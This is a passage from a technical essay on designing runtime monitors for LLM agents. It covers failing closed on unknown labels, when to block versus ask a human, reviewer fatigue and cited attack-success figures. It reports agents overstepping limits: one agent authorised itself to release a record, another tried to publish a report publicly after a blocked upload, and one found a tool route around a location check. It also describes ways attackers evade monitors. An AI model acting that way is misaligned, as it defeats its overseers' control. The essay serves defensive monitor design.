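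Rule C needs separate treatment because its value is always U when the agent proposes an email, since the required audit entry comes later. Failing closed on that value would block every customer-data email. The monitor should fail closed only on missing labels, which it can recognise from the set of possible verdicts. If an audit entry is overdue, the monitor can instead block the end of the run or the next email.

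Failing closed also protects against people who hide information. In access control, which governs who may open which files, a user can sometimes gain access by withholding an attribute. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call a policy resistant if any request it allows would still be allowed with more information. A monitor that uses Kleene's tables and fails closed is resistant to missing labels, because it allows a call only when the value is true, and by the theorem of Basin and colleagues, new labels cannot change that value. If the monitor failed open, an attacker could disguise customer data so that the labeler abstains on c, and the email would go out.

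Abstaining offers this protection only if the record shows what is missing. One policy in Griesmayer and Morisset's paper denies access to Austrians and allows everyone else. A person with both French and Austrian nationality can get in by reporting only the French one. The request contains a nationality, so nothing looks missing. A truncated email body can mislead a labeler in the same way if it looks complete.

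### Rules with no safe default

The two-approvals rule requires the legal department's approval for an email that contains customer data (c) and the manager's approval for any other email, so c occurs with both polarities. If only the manager has approved, a monitor that assumes c is false may let a violation through. If only the legal department has approved, the same risk comes from assuming c is true. A monitor that keeps c unknown and fails closed blocks the email in both cases.

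Bui and Stoller (2020), in *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values*, make the same argument for access rules. If a program treats "the employer is LargeBank" as false when the employer is unknown, it must treat "the employer is not LargeBank" as true, and may grant access because of it. They keep unknown separate from false while evaluating a rule, and treat unknown as false only in the final result. The database language SQL handles missing values similarly.

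Two rules can create the same conflict even if neither does so alone. Suppose the company adds the rule that every approval must eventually lead to an email, G(a → F s). The worst value of a is false for Rule A but true for the new rule. A developer could keep a separate default for each rule. But if the program writes "false" into a shared record at call 2, the new rule won't require an email for that call.

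Even for Rule A alone, where the defaults block the right calls, an explicit unknown is useful. A monitor that filled in "false" would tell a blocked agent that the manager had refused, when in fact nobody could read the manager's answer. It also could not distinguish doubtful calls from clear violations, so it could not choose between blocking and asking.

Access-control standards keep the distinction for similar reasons. In OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard, a condition can be true, false or "indeterminate", and the decision based on it can also be indeterminate. *PTaCL* (2011), a research language, returns the set of decisions that could have resulted if the missing attributes had been present. Griesmayer and Morisset note that the program enforcing the decision can then treat an inconclusive answer as a denial, or as permission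 if permission is among the possible decisions.

### A monitor that marks heuristic judgements

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of acting on a doubtful verdict. Its main example is an agent that plans medical evacuations and handles casualty records. One component of the monitor checks locations, including where data may travel, another checks the order of events, and a third checks what texts say.

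Each component returns one of RV-LTL's four values, but "presumably" here means that a heuristic produced the judgement, whereas in RV-LTL it refers to calls that the agent has not made yet. Reusing the word causes no confusion because all of these rules concern the past or the present state. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a rule like C would bring back uncertainty about the future, and each verdict would then need two marks, one for each kind of uncertainty.

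The monitor ranks the values, from lowest to highest, as satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated, and takes the highest one that any component returns. A heuristic alone can therefore raise the verdict to presumably violated, but never to violated.

The paper compares two policies, each on nine attacks and nine harmless runs.

| Policy | Definite violation | Presumed violation | Attacks that succeed | Harmless runs refused |
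|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | refuse | pass to the operator | 11% | 0% |
| precautionary | refuse | refuse | 0% | 0% |

The 11% is a single attack, involving a casualty record that has no classification marking and that only the text component's word list recognises. Under the default policy the monitor passes the call to the operator, and this counts as a successful attack even though the operator might stop the call. The 11% therefore doesn't show that blocking is safer than asking a careful person. The suites also don't show how much harmless work blocking would disrupt, because no harmless run raised a presumed violation.

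The memory of earlier events makes a larger difference. Without a monitor, all nine attacks succeed. A guardrail that judges each call separately lets 67% succeed and refuses a third of the harmless runs. Single components of the new monitor let 78% of attacks succeed, and pairs of components let 33% to 56% succeed.

The monitor tries out each call before the agent may execute it:

1. It applies the call's effects to a copy of its world model, which stores where each record is, which data channels are open and who has authorised what.
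2. It checks all rules on the copy.
3. It undoes the effects.
4. It executes the real call only if the policy permits the combined verdict.

The monitor tries each call on a copy of the run first, so a refused call changes nothing. In one attack, the agent opens a data channel to a partner who isn't allowed to have the records, and the monitor refuses that step before any record has moved. For the emails in the example run, the copy would be the run so far plus one more position. But a trial can only show effects that the model predicts. If nobody knows whether `update_ticket` writes an audit entry, g stays unknown in the trial too.

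The evidence is limited. The word list has no measured error rate, and an attacker can get around it by paraphrasing. None of the nine attacks succeeded, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate of up to 30%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 random variations. The monitor missed no attack and refused no harmless run among them, but they vary the same few attack patterns. A second set of tests, about military supplies, gave identical results because its attacks mirror those in the first set.

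None of the four values represents the case where a labeler cannot tell whether a proposition is true. Kekatos and colleagues suggest mapping a future classifier's abstentions to the two "presumably" values. Neither policy blocks "presumably satisfied", so an abstention mapped to it would fail open.

The monitor can also miss violations when facts are missing, because it evaluates a condition about something undefined as false. A record that does not exist yet is therefore never "outside its permitted area", which is sensible. But if the record existed and its location were missing, the same convention would hide a violation.

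### Wearing out the reviewer

The earlier calculation assumed that the person asked always answers correctly, which may not hold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

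Suppose the person catches a share r of the violations and never rejects a lawful call. Asking then costs E + q(1 − r)L, and it is best when

E/(rL) < q < (B − E)/(B + (1 − r)L).

With L = 100, B = 5 and E = 1, the range depends strongly on r.

| Violations the person catches | Asking is best when q is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% and 80% |
| 90% | 1.1% and 27% |
| 50% | 2% and 7.3% |
| 21% or less | never |

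By this measure, asking the testers was not worthwhile at any point in a session because they were too inattentive. The table also shows that a monitor should block a likely violation without asking, even when the reviewer is fairly good, and ask only about calls that are probably lawful.

The testers worked on a project that was not their own, which may have made them less careful, but similar problems are reported in practice. Among 290 reports of problems with agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 80 in which users had switched to automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. Such habits also affect the labels. If a manager approves out of habit, the labeler correctly records *a* as true,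 and Rule A holds even though nobody considered the email.

These findings are a reason not to ask about every action. A monitor with an explicit unknown asks only when a missing label would change the verdict on a proposed call. Other measures reduce the number of questions further. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

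The content of the question also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. A plan gives a reader more to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that a bare prompt is often not enough because the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere in the run. An operator who sees only "send this email?" cannot know that the manager's reply at call 2 was vague, so the prompt should quote that reply.

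*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's classifier, which has to answer yes or no, let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses examined, it identified the danger but treated an earlier remark, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to something more drastic. A third answer for "consent unclear" would fit these cases, although Anthropic doesn't report testing one.

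The answer must also come from someone other than the agent. In an early version of the evacuation system, the agent could authorise itself to release a record, and the monitor accepted the authorisation. Kekatos and colleagues now record who issued each authorisation.

### Stopping useful work

If a labeler abstains often, a monitor that fails closed may stop so much lawful work that people switch it off. Forcing a yes-or-no decision doesn't avoid this problem. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that score how strongly outside content influenced an action. At settings that never flagged an authorised action, they missed 75% of unauthorised actions with one model and 62.5% with another. Stricter settings caught more unauthorised actions but also flagged authorised ones.

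The damage depends on B, the harm from a mistaken block, and a developer can make B small. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. The classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, and each of these blocks usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user, or stops if no user is present. If a mistaken block does less harm than a question (B < E), asking first is never the better choice, because the upper threshold 1 − E/B is below zero.

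In the example run, a block at call 3 would send the agent back to the manager for a clear answer, as it does at call 5 anyway. This still takes a person's time, but the question goes to the one who knows the answer.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how often an agent recovers from a monitor's refusal. They ran 400 simulated missions with a simple scripted planner that did not know the rules about releasing records. Without the monitor, all the missions delivered the record, but 77% broke a rule. With it, 85% delivered the record and none broke a rule. Of the 308 missions with a refusal, 80.5% still ended in a permitted delivery, typically after two extra calls. The other 60 had no permitted destination within reach, so the monitor was right to stop them. However, all verdicts in this experiment were definite. When a monitor blocks on an unknown, some of the abandoned missions will have been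 lawful.

A block can also lead an agent to try something worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website, but the classifier stopped it. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a record in a forbidden location without passing the location check, and the agent came across one such route by itself. Blocking `send_email` when a label is unknown is therefore safe only if the monitor checks every other tool that can send the same data out.
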